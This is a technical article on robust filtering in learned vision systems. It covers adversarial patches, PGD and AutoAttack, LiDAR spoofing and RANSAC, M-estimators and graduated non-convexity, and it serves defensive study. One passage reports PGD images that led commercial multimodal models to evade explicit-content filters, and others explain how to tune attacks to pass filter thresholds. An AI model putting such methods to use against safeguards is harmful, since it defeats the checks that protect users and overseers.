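# Filtering corrupted and adversarial evidence in learned vision systems

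## What it means to filter corrupted visual evidence

A learned vision system is trained on examples, rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to make judgements about images, such as a class label, a box around a pedestrian, or the position of the camera. Nearly all such systems combine many small pieces of evidence, some of which may be wrong. Filtering means finding the wrong pieces and limiting their effect on the combined result. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s as robust statistics, and by the late 1990s computer vision researchers had borrowed and extended their methods to recover surfaces and camera positions from images. The problem is harder with neural networks because people have learned to construct false evidence on purpose.

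### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier commonly takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and first computes features, which are vectors of numbers that each describe some part of the image. In a convolutional network, the older design, small pattern detectors slide across the image and produce a grid of features, one per position. A transformer divides the image into squares and computes one feature vector, called a token, for each square. The squares are often 16 pixels on a side, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each layer of the transformer then replaces every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, using "attention" weights computed from the tokens themselves. In the next step, called aggregation, the network combines the features into a single vector by taking a plain mean or an attention-weighted sum. A last layer turns that vector into a score for each class, and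 the network outputs the class with the highest score.

A unit is the piece of evidence that a filter keeps or discards. In this example it could be an image region, a feature or a token. In other systems it is a point match (a pair of positions in two photographs that supposedly show the same physical point), an image in a batch, or a message from another vehicle reporting what its sensors detected.

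A filter can act at any stage of this chain. At the input, the corruption is still confined to one place, but the filter has only raw pixels to work with. Inside the network, features carry more meaning, but the mixing layers may have spread the influence of one bad region over many tokens. Filters there usually replace the mean with an aggregation rule that corrupted values shift less easily. At the output, it is too late to remove the corruption, so the system can only compare answers, for instance from several masked copies of the same image, and decide whether to trust them.

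Once a filter has flagged a unit, it can discard it, give it less weight, repair it (for example, by filling a masked region from its surroundings), or make the whole system refuse to answer. Discarding is down-weighting with a weight of zero. Vepakomma's lecture notes, *Robustness in train and test time*, describe a statistical method for reducing weights gradually: compute the weighted mean, look for a direction in which the data spread too widely, reduce the weights of the points most responsible for that spread, and repeat until the spread looks normal. Each of these actions does harm when the filter is wrong. For example, discarding a good unit loses information, and a vision system driving a car in traffic cannot refuse to answer for long.

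### Three sources of corruption

The oldest source of corruption is random error. For example, when the sun reflects off a wet road into the lens, a group of pixels saturates, and the feature computed there has nothing to do with the road. Stewart (1999), in *Robust Parameter Estimation in Computer Vision*, lists such highlights and saturated sensors along with mistakes by edge and corner detectors. He points out that these errors can be arbitrarily large, so averaging does not cancel them the way it cancels small noise.

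Distribution shift is a difference, not caused by an attacker, between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Vepakomma's example is dogs photographed in a forest and dogs photographed on roads. Every pixel of the road picture may be accurate, but the relation the model learned between pixels and labels fails. A shift can therefore affect all the units at once and leave no clean majority to compare the others with. Shifts also tend to reduce accuracy in a regular way. Vepakomma reports that when researchers plot the accuracy of many models on the original data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points fall close to a straight line, even when the shift is from photographs to cartoons.

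An attacker can instead design the corruption to cause a particular error. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the classifier's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker's pattern over many images, positions, rotations and sizes so that it would work in new scenes. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well, which suggests that the sticker's effect came mostly from the optimisation rather than from its resemblance to a toaster.

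Random errors are untargeted, whereas an attacker searches for the most harmful error that the filter lets through, and this undermines ordinary testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who can compute where the failure lies can find it directly. For instance, patch attackers first put their patches in a fixed corner or at the centre of the object, but later attackers, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), optimised the position together with the pattern.

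Statistical theory has a matching distinction. In Peter Huber's classical contamination model, a fraction of the data comes from another, possibly hostile, source. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) concentrates on a stronger adversary, who inspects all the samples before replacing any he chooses, up to a fixed fraction, and so can remove good evidence as well as add bad evidence.

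### Nine features, one of them wrong

Suppose nine features describe the same surface, each with a single number: 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. The true value is 5. The mean, the median (the middle value after sorting) and a trimmed mean, which here drops the smallest and largest values and averages the other seven, all give 5. Now suppose corruption changes the 4.7 to 15, then to 1,000, and then changes more of the features, smallest first, to 1,000.

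| Corruption | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One value at 15 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One value at 1,000 | 115.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Two values at 1,000 | 226.2 | 147.3 | 5.2 |
| Four values at 1,000 | 447.3 | 431.6 | 5.4 |
| Five values at 1,000 | 557.9 | 573.7 | 1,000 |

An inlier is a unit that agrees with the true scene up to small noise, and an outlier is one that does not. The corrupted fraction, β, is the share of units that are outliers. A robust estimator is an aggregation rule whose result stays close to the truth when some units are arbitrary, and its breakdown point is the smallest corrupted fraction that can move the result arbitrarily far. For the nine features, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean, 2/9 for this trimmed mean and 5/9 for the median. As the number of units grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero and the median's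 approaches one half.

One half is also the upper limit for any sensible estimator. Stewart explains that once outliers form the majority, an attacker can arrange them to look like the better fit. Estimators that ignore the data can exceed this limit. One that always returns 5 never breaks down, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) excludes such constant estimators. The robust methods of geometric vision are meant to give similar protection when the unknown is a line or a camera position instead of a single number. They include M-estimators, which let the penalty on large errors grow more slowly than the square of the error, and RANSAC, which fits models to small random subsets of the data.

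Stewart warns that an estimate can be plainly wrong without having broken down. With four corrupted features, for example, the median is 5.4, at the very edge of the clean values. Kamath's survey gives a bound on the error for bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1. With n samples, of which a fraction β are corrupted, the median misses the true mean by at most a constant times (1/√n + β). More data shrinks only the first term. Simple remedies work less well on real features, which are vectors of hundreds of numbers. If one takes the median of each coordinate separately, the error due to corruption can grow with the square root of the number of coordinates.

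An attacker who knows a filter's threshold can do better still. Suppose the filter discards every value more than 1.0 away from the median and averages the rest. If the attacker sets four values to 1,000, the filter removes all four and returns 5.2. If the attacker sets them to 6.4 instead, the median is again 5.4 and each false value lies exactly 1.0 from it. The filter then keeps all nine values and returns 5.73, an error more than three times as large as when the false values were 1,000.

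A filter's results also depend on the point from which it measures distance. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) take five measurements of a length, all near 6.3, and misplace a decimal point in one so that it becomes 63.1. The mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the error raises both the mean and the standard deviation, so it lies only 1.79 standard deviations away and the rule misses it. Statisticians call this masking. When they instead measure distance from the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median, the same error is 1,277.5 units away.

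A filter detects only whether a unit of evidence disagrees with the others, and a unit that disagrees can still be correct. Rousseeuw and Hubert analyse a star cluster in which four giant stars lie far from the line that fits the rest, yet all four are correct observations. Similarly, if a child's head shows above a parked car in a street scene, a few features support the child and hundreds support the car and the road. A filter that favours the majority too strongly could discard the few features that show the child.

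### Attacks, and how researchers score defences

Any claim that a filter works needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning along the same lines. Most work on images assumes one of two limits on what the attacker can change. In a patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in a limited region to any values. *PatchGuard* (2020) lets that region lie anywhere, even over the object itself, and assumes only that the defender knows an upper bound on its size. In a dense perturbation, the attacker can change every pixel, but only by a small amount, often at most 8/255 of the pixel range, which people rarely notice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that physical attackers mostly choose patches because printing a pattern and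 photographing it again destroys faint detail. A patch leaves most of the image clean, so a filter can discard the corrupted parts and rely on the rest. This approach fails when a dense perturbation leaves no clean pixels.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to send in images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows everything except small, replaceable secrets such as fresh random numbers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also cautions that a defence that has passed only black-box tests may work only because the attacker doesn't know how it works. The attacker who chose 6.4 in the example above used an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*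 (2018) defines as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a system gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image and computes how the network's loss, its measure of error, changes with each pixel. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. One step is x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L)), where x is the current image, L the loss, α the step size and Proj the clipping.

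Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used PGD for defence. They trained networks on the images it produced, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. PGD remains effective for attackers who cannot inspect the target model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available image-text models to make images that misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models, their attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade explicit-content filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

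AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because PGD with a badly chosen step size or loss can miss adversarial images. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports accuracy under AutoAttack. It had more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

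Croce and Hein propose the battery as a minimum test, and it does not replace an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked on all of them.

Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack allowed, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented, can change the output for a given input, so the share of inputs with both a correct output and a certificate cannot exceed the accuracy under the worst attack. *PatchGuard* and *PatchCleanser* (2021) both provide such proofs against patches. A certificate for one patch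 of a given size does not cover a larger patch or a faint change to every pixel.

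## Stating what can be corrupted and how much of it

Before choosing a filter, its designer has to specify which unit can be corrupted, the maximum number of units the attacker can corrupt, and what the attacker knows. *PatchGuard* considers a white-box attacker who can change only the pixels inside one square region. Let x be the clean image and p a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can submit any image of the form (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the attacker chooses x″ freely.

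The fraction of an image that an attack corrupts can vary greatly with the unit being counted. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. If the unit is a transformer's token, computed from a square 16 pixels wide, the patch touches four of the 196 squares (2%) when it lines up with the grid and up to nine (4.6%) when it does not. If the unit is the whole image, the corrupted fraction is 100%.

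A larger unit of corruption can also help the defender. In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other grids of features computed from their own sensors, and each vehicle merges the grids it receives with its own. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls m of n vehicles, knows the whole model and may change every value in the grids those vehicles send by up to 0.1. Any feature in those grids may be corrupted, but the messages from the other n − m vehicles are untouched. A filter that compares whole messages can therefore use the clean ones as a reference, which is not possible for a filter that looks for bad features inside a single message.

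| Unit | How an attacker reaches it | Is a clean majority plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Image region | Sticker, poster or projected light in the scene; changes to the image file | Yes for a small patch; no if every pixel changes |
| Token | Any pixel in the token's square; after one attention layer, any pixel in the image | Yes before the first attention layer; not guaranteed after it |
| Point match | Misleading texture in the scene, or false laser returns in a distance sensor | Often, but the false matches may agree with each other |
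| Batch sample | Sending images to a system that processes or learns from them in groups | Only if the attacker supplies less than half of the batch |
| Vehicle message | Controlling a vehicle, or altering its messages on the way | Yes among many honest vehicles; doubtful with one or two neighbours |

### Sparse and dense corruption

All outlier filtering requires enough clean units for the corrupted ones to stand out. The median requires more than half of the units to be clean. A patch can leave enough units clean, but a dense perturbation does not.

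If an attacker adds 0.5 to each of the nine features from the earlier example, which run from 4.6 to 5.4 around a true value of 5, the mean and the median both move to 5.5. The spread doesn't change, so no value stands out, and discarding any of them cannot bring the estimate back to 5. The corrupted fraction is 1, although each change is small.

Small changes to pixels can also add up to a large change in a feature. A feature computed from a colour window of 17 by 17 pixels depends on 17 × 17 × 3 = 867 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the feature is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. An attacker can then change the sum about as much by moving every number by 8/255 of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, as by moving 27 of them across their full range. Defences against dense perturbations therefore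 have to make the features themselves less sensitive, as adversarial training tries to do, rather than select among them.

### How many features a patch reaches

For a convolutional network, a designer can calculate the bound on corrupted features from the geometry. Each feature depends only on a window of the image r pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start s pixels apart (the stride).

Consider a single row of pixels first. The window of feature number i covers pixels i·s to i·s + r − 1, and a patch of width p covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when i·s lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and a run of that length contains at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ multiples of s, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same count holds for columns, so the patch reaches at most a square block of features with side

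⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉.

*PatchGuard* applies this formula to BagNet, a variant of the common convolutional network ResNet-50 that keeps its windows small by replacing many 3 × 3 pattern detectors with 1 × 1 ones. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the affected block is at most 48/8 = 6 features on a side, or 36 features in total. The network has 26 × 26 = 676 features on a 224-pixel image, so β is at most 5.3%. A patch one pixel wider could reach a 7 × 7 block, or 49 features.

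Smaller windows tighten the bound. With windows 9 pixels wide, the 32-pixel patch reaches 25 of 729 features (3.4%), and with windows 33 pixels wide it reaches 64 of 576 (11%). Smaller windows also reduce accuracy, because a feature that depends on a 9-pixel window carries little information about what the object is. The bound overstates the patch's effect, because a feature depends mostly on the centre of its window and may hardly change when the patch only clips the edge.

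Each feature in an ordinary ResNet-50 has a window 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Every feature can therefore depend on every pixel, so counting the features a patch can reach no longer limits the corruption. In *PatchGuard*'s experiment on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made this network give the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The share of individual features that pointed to a wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the patch produced some extremely large values that dominated the mean.

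### Attention and the spread of corruption

Transformers have the same problem after a single layer. From each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The new token i is a weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), where sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d.

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the dimension of these vectors. An exponential is never zero, so every new token depends at least slightly on every old one.

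An attacker can make that dependence large. If all 196 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/196, about 0.5%. If the attacker raises the score of a token he controls by 10, its weight rises to 99%, and the new token is almost a copy of it. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes patches built to do this for all the queries at once. Patches that covered 0.5% of the input, about the area of one token's square, reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers on ImageNet to 0%. Small windows limit how far a patch's influence spreads in a convolutional network, but in a transformer the spread depends on the patch's content, which the attacker chooses.

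*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reached the same diagnosis and tested a simple remedy: smoothing the attention weights by dividing the scores by a "temperature". In the example above, dividing by 5 would cut the attacker's weight from 99% to under 4%. Smoothing improved robustness and rarely reduced clean accuracy, but it does not restore a bound on the number of tokens affected. The attack also depended on exact alignment with the token grid, and a shift of a single pixel destroyed the structure of the perturbation. That probably makes this attack harder to carry out with a printed sticker and a moving camera.

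### Attacks outside the computer

In their survey, Wang and colleagues list printed patches, hats, T-shirts and projected light as ways to carry an attack pattern, and note that printer resolution, paper, weather, viewing angle and camera quality can all weaken it. Projected light fits the assumption that few units are corrupted if the beam falls on a limited area, but not if it changes the whole scene.

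Some of the most discouraging results for attackers come from tests on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used three published methods to make printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four recent car models. Since outsiders cannot inspect a manufacturer's software, they computed the stickers on two publicly available detectors and relied on the effect carrying over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, driving each three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

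Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had driven past its position. When the experimenters showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, these cars still displayed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments, all independent, and the attack succeeds at each with 90% probability, it hides the sign only 12% of the time. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it.

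Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that does not exist, since one false detection is enough. With the same 20 moments, a 10% success rate at each gives him an 88% chance overall. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that sign detectors report as stop or speed limit signs. The pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types, and 97% of the time on the sign recognition systems of two production car brands. These results come from the attack's designers, two of whom also worked on the four-car test. The earlier 6.67% figure is for hiding signs and the 97% figure is for faking them, so the difference does not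 show a year's progress.

Stickers on road signs and false road signs both change a small part of the camera image, so both attacks fit the assumption when the unit is an image region. A sticker leaves part of the real sign visible, so a filter that masks the sticker may recover the sign. A false sign has no clean part, but the filter only has to remove the region that contains it.

Distance sensors are a harder case. A LiDAR measures distances by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. An attacker can aim a stronger laser at the sensor and overwrite what it measures. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed such a laser beside a private test road, 10 metres from a pedestrian, and drove a car towards them four times at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack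 hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time at every distance from 70 metres down to 20 metres, the braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the software found the pedestrian every time between 20 and 30 metres.

A variant of the attack targets newer sensors that mark their own pulses with a timing pattern. It succeeded every time at more than 50 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the detector in that test found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases at that distance without an attack.

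This attack is sparse relative to the whole scan. The variant for newer sensors, for example, removed at least 96% of the points within an angle of 20 degrees, about 6% of a full circle. But it left almost no clean points on the pedestrian and no outliers for a filter to discard, so the filter would have to detect that points were missing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors can also hide real objects from a LiDAR or create phantom ones, without any electronics. Another sensor may limit the damage. In *SoK* (2025), which traces how sensor attacks pass through a self-driving system, such an attack leads to a missed object only where the LiDAR dominates the combination of sensors. But if the only two sensors are a camera and a LiDAR, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between them.

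A clear majority of clean points may not be enough when the false ones agree with each other. Self-driving vehicles often work out their position by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier scans or to a map. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three matching algorithms it targeted. Such attacks had worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, until *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them work in streets and buildings. It injects a false wall across 80 degrees of the scan, or 22% of the circle. The wall moves steadily towards or away from the sensor, and because it is flat or has a single corner, its points all push the estimate in a consistent direction.

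The attacker chooses the wall's speed to pass the filter. Matching algorithms pair each point with a nearby point in the earlier data and discard the pair if the two points are too far apart. With a limit of 1 metre and ten scans per second, the most damaging speed was 9.8 metres per second, which moves the wall 0.98 metres between scans. With a limit of 0.5 metres, it was 4.9 metres per second. Setting the false features to 6.4 in the earlier example followed the same strategy of staying just inside the threshold.

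Nagata and colleagues simulated the laser at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. A fixed, curved wall across the same 80 degrees succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the moving wall. In an indoor test with a real laser the rate was close to 100%, but that figure comes from running the algorithms 100 times on each recording, so it is weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks would be. Their proposed defence uses the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation directly and which the laser cannot reach. It compares their readings with the estimated motion and ignores the LiDAR position when the two disagree. In simulation it detected 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

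## The robust estimators of geometric vision, step by step

Once a designer has a bound on the corrupted fraction, they can choose an estimator. The main candidates come from the task of finding the transformation between two photographs of the same flat surface, such as the front of a building. A detector picks out distinctive points in each photograph, and a matcher pairs those that look alike. False matches are routine. Suppose the matcher returns 100 point matches and only 40 are correct. The unit is a point match, and β is 0.6.

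For a flat surface, the transformation is a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H. It maps the point (x, y) in the first image to (u/s, v/s) in the second, where (u, v, s) = H(x, y, 1). Multiplying H by a nonzero constant doesn't change this mapping, so H has eight unknowns rather than nine. Each match gives two equations, one per coordinate, so four matches determine H. The residual r of a match is the distance in pixels between where H maps the point and where the matcher found it. Least squares would choose the H with the smallest sum of r² over all 100 matches, and the 60 false ones, with residuals of perhaps hundreds of pixels, would dominate that sum.

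### RANSAC

Fischler and Bolles published RANSAC in 1981. Meer (2020), in *Are Deep Neural Networks "Robust"?*, sets out its loop, which for a homography runs as follows:

1. Draw four different matches at random.
2. Compute H from these four.
3. Compute the residuals of all 100 matches under this H.
4. Count the matches with a residual below a threshold c, for example 3 pixels. These are the inliers of this H.

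After N trials, the program keeps the H with the most inliers and refits it to those inliers by least squares. The method works because four correct matches give an H that fits nearly all 40 correct matches, whereas a sample containing a false match usually gives an H that fits few other matches.

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. A sample of m matches is clean with probability of about (1 − β)^m, here 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. The chance that N samples in a row all contain a false match is therefore (1 − 0.0256)^N. To get at least one clean sample with probability p, this chance has to be at most 1 − p, which gives

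N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − β)^m).

With p = 0.99, N = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9744 ≈ 177.6, so 178 trials are enough. Trying every possible set of four would take 3,921,225 trials.

N grows quickly with both m and β. The table uses p = 0.99. The essential matrix describes the relative position of two cameras with known lens parameters, and the fundamental matrix is its counterpart for cameras whose lens parameters are unknown.

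| Model and sample size m | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of two 3D point clouds, 3 | 11 | 35 | 70 | 574 |
| Homography, 4 | 17 | 72 | 178 | 2,876 |
| Essential matrix, 5 | 26 | 146 | 448 | 14,389 |
| Fundamental matrix, 7 | 54 | 588 | 2,809 | 359,777 |

The formula is slightly wrong, as Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025) point out in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*. Once the program has drawn one correct match, only 39 of the remaining 99 are correct. The exact probability of a clean sample is therefore 40/100 × 39/99 × 38/98 × 37/97 = 0.0233, so a 99% chance of success requires 196 trials. With 178 trials, the chance is 98.5%. The error is larger when there are fewer matches. With 20 matches, 8 of them correct, the exact number of trials is 317, while the usual formula still gives 178.

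Only two of the 22 open-source projects that Schönberger and colleagues list use the exact probability. The researchers measured its effect on real image pairs with a score that rewards small errors in the estimated camera pose, up to a limit of 10 degrees. For homographies from 20 matches, with p = 0.95, the exact rule raised the score from 5.87 to 6.48 out of 100 and the running time from 0.2 to 0.7 milliseconds. With 100 matches the score barely changed (17.32 against 17.33), so the correction matters little for the running task.

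In practice β is unknown, so most programs recompute N whenever they find a better H, using its share of inliers to estimate 1 − β. If the best H so far has 25 inliers, N is 1,177. When a later sample raises the count to 40, N drops to 178, and the loop may already have drawn enough samples to stop.

A clean sample can still give a poor H, because correct matches contain noise of about a pixel. If the four points lie close together, that noise can shift the far side of the image by many pixels. *SupeRANSAC* (Barath, 2025) describes a pipeline that tries the matches with the best matching scores first and rejects a sample if the quadrilateral formed by its four points crosses itself. The pipeline stops scoring an H as soon as the remaining matches could not lift it above the current best. It refits a promising H to larger samples drawn from the inliers, using 28 matches at a time instead of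 four when the set of matches is large.

RANSAC can succeed even when most of the matches are false, because its threshold defines which matches count as agreeing. Least median of squares, a statistical method from 1984, needs no threshold. It picks the H with the smallest median squared residual. But like the median itself, it needs most of the matches to be correct, so it can't handle 60 false matches out of 100. Stewart notes that RANSAC has a corresponding weakness, since it can also report a small group of matches that agree by chance.

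### M-estimators and reweighting

RANSAC's score charges nothing for a residual below c and a fixed price for any larger one. An M-estimator uses a graded penalty ρ instead, and chooses the transformation that minimises the sum

Σ ρ(rᵢ)

over all matches. Least squares is the case ρ(r) = r². The derivative of ρ measures how hard a match pulls on the estimate. Dividing the pull by that of the ordinary square gives the weight w = ρ′(r)/(2r) that the penalty implies. The table uses c = 3 pixels.

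| Penalty | ρ(r) | Weight w | w at r = 1 | w at r = 6 | w at r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | r² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber | r² up to c, then 2c\|r\| − c² | 1 up to c, then c/\|r\| | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Geman–McClure | c²r²/(c² + r²) | (c²/(c² + r²))² | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.000006 |
| Truncated quadratic | r² up to c, then c² | 1 up to c, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) alternates between computing weights from the current residuals and solving a weighted least-squares problem with those weights fixed. Some attempts to make attention layers robust use the same alternation.

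To follow one iteration by hand, suppose the second photograph is only a sideways shift of the first, so that the shift t is the single unknown, and take five of the matches. They give shifts of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 70 pixels, and the true shift is 20. Least squares returns the mean, 30. The residuals from 30 have sizes 11, 10, 10, 9 and 40, so the Huber weights are 0.273, 0.3, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.075. The weighted mean is

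(0.273 × 19 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.333 × 21 + 0.075 × 70) / 1.281 = 23.0.

The next iteration gives 20.9, and the process settles at 20.75. It never reaches 20, because under the Huber penalty the false match pulls on the estimate with constant strength however far away it is. One false match in five causes limited error, but in the full task, 60 false matches all lying to one side would outweigh the 40 correct ones.

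The truncated quadratic removes that pull but makes the result depend on the starting point. From a start of 22, IRLS gives the four correct matches a weight of 1 and the false one a weight of 0, and returns exactly 20. From 30, every residual exceeds 3 pixels, so all the weights are zero and there is nothing to fit. From 69, IRLS keeps only the false match and converges to 70. The total penalty there is 36, compared with 11 at the correct answer, but no small step away from 70 reduces it, so 70 is a local minimum. Penalties whose pull fades to zero commonly produce local minima.

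Stewart reports that IRLS started from least squares did not reach the right answer in experiments estimating fundamental matrices with 10% to 15% false matches. He also explains that standard M-estimators in regression have a breakdown point of zero because one false point far out along the horizontal axis can rotate the fitted line towards itself. Both problems become manageable if IRLS starts from a robust estimate and uses a penalty that flattens quickly. Many systems therefore use RANSAC to find the starting estimate and an M-estimator to refine it. Barath finishes with IRLS and halves the inlier threshold at each round. *DLOSAC* (2026) describes an established RANSAC variant that refines its candidates with the truncated quadratic.

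### A robust penalty is a choice of weights

Black and Rangarajan proved in 1996 that minimising a robust penalty is equivalent to choosing a weight between 0 and 1 for every unit, if the choice also carries a price. The problem becomes

minimise Σ [wᵢ rᵢ² + Φ(wᵢ)] over the transformation and all the weights,

where Φ(w) is the price of giving a match less than full weight. For the truncated quadratic the equivalence takes one line. Let w be 0 or 1 and let discarding a match cost c². Keeping the match costs r² and discarding it costs c², so the cheaper option costs min(r², c²), which is the truncated quadratic. A threshold of 3 pixels therefore means that discarding a match costs 9.

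Geman–McClure allows weights between 0 and 1, with Φ(w) = c²(√w − 1)². For a match with r = 6 and c = 3, the best weight is w = 0.04. The weighted residual is then 0.04 × 36 = 1.44 and Φ(w) is 9 × (0.2 − 1)² = 5.76. They add up to 7.2, the same value the original penalty c²r²/(c² + r²) gives. The theorem covers penalties whose slope, when plotted against r², starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. It is useful in practice because fixing the weights leaves only a least-squares problem, and good solvers exist for many of those.

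Graduated non-convexity (GNC) uses this equivalence to remove the need for a good start. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, replace the truncated quadratic with a family of penalties controlled by a number μ. Near μ = 0 the penalty is almost convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima to get stuck in. As μ grows, it turns into the truncated quadratic. At each stage the weight of a match is

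- 1 if r² is below c²μ/(μ + 1),
- 0 if r² is above c²(μ + 1)/μ,
- (c/|r|)√(μ(μ + 1)) − μ in between.

The algorithm begins with all weights at 1 and solves the least-squares problem. It then sets μ = c²/(2R² − c²), where R is the largest residual. This sets the limit for discarding a match at 2R², so the first update discards nothing. After that, it updates the weights, solves again, multiplies μ by 1.4 and repeats.

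For the five shifts, the first solution is again 30 and the largest residual is 40, which gives μ = 0.0028. The correct matches get weights between 0.012 and 0.015, and the false one gets 0.0012. Only the ratios of the weights affect the weighted mean, which is 21.1. At the next value of μ, the false match lies beyond the limit and its weight falls to zero. After twelve increases in μ, all four correct matches have a weight of 1 and the estimate is 20. Plain IRLS with the truncated quadratic could not improve the same starting estimate.

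Yang and colleagues tested GNC on aligning two copies of a 3D scan of a toy rabbit from 100 matches, a task similar to the running example, with random points as outliers. GNC and RANSAC were about equally accurate up to 80% outliers, and both failed at 90%. At 80%, GNC took 22 to 23 milliseconds and RANSAC took 218 milliseconds. In another test, which fitted a 3D car model to image points, RANSAC failed at 60% outliers, while GNC kept working up to 70%.

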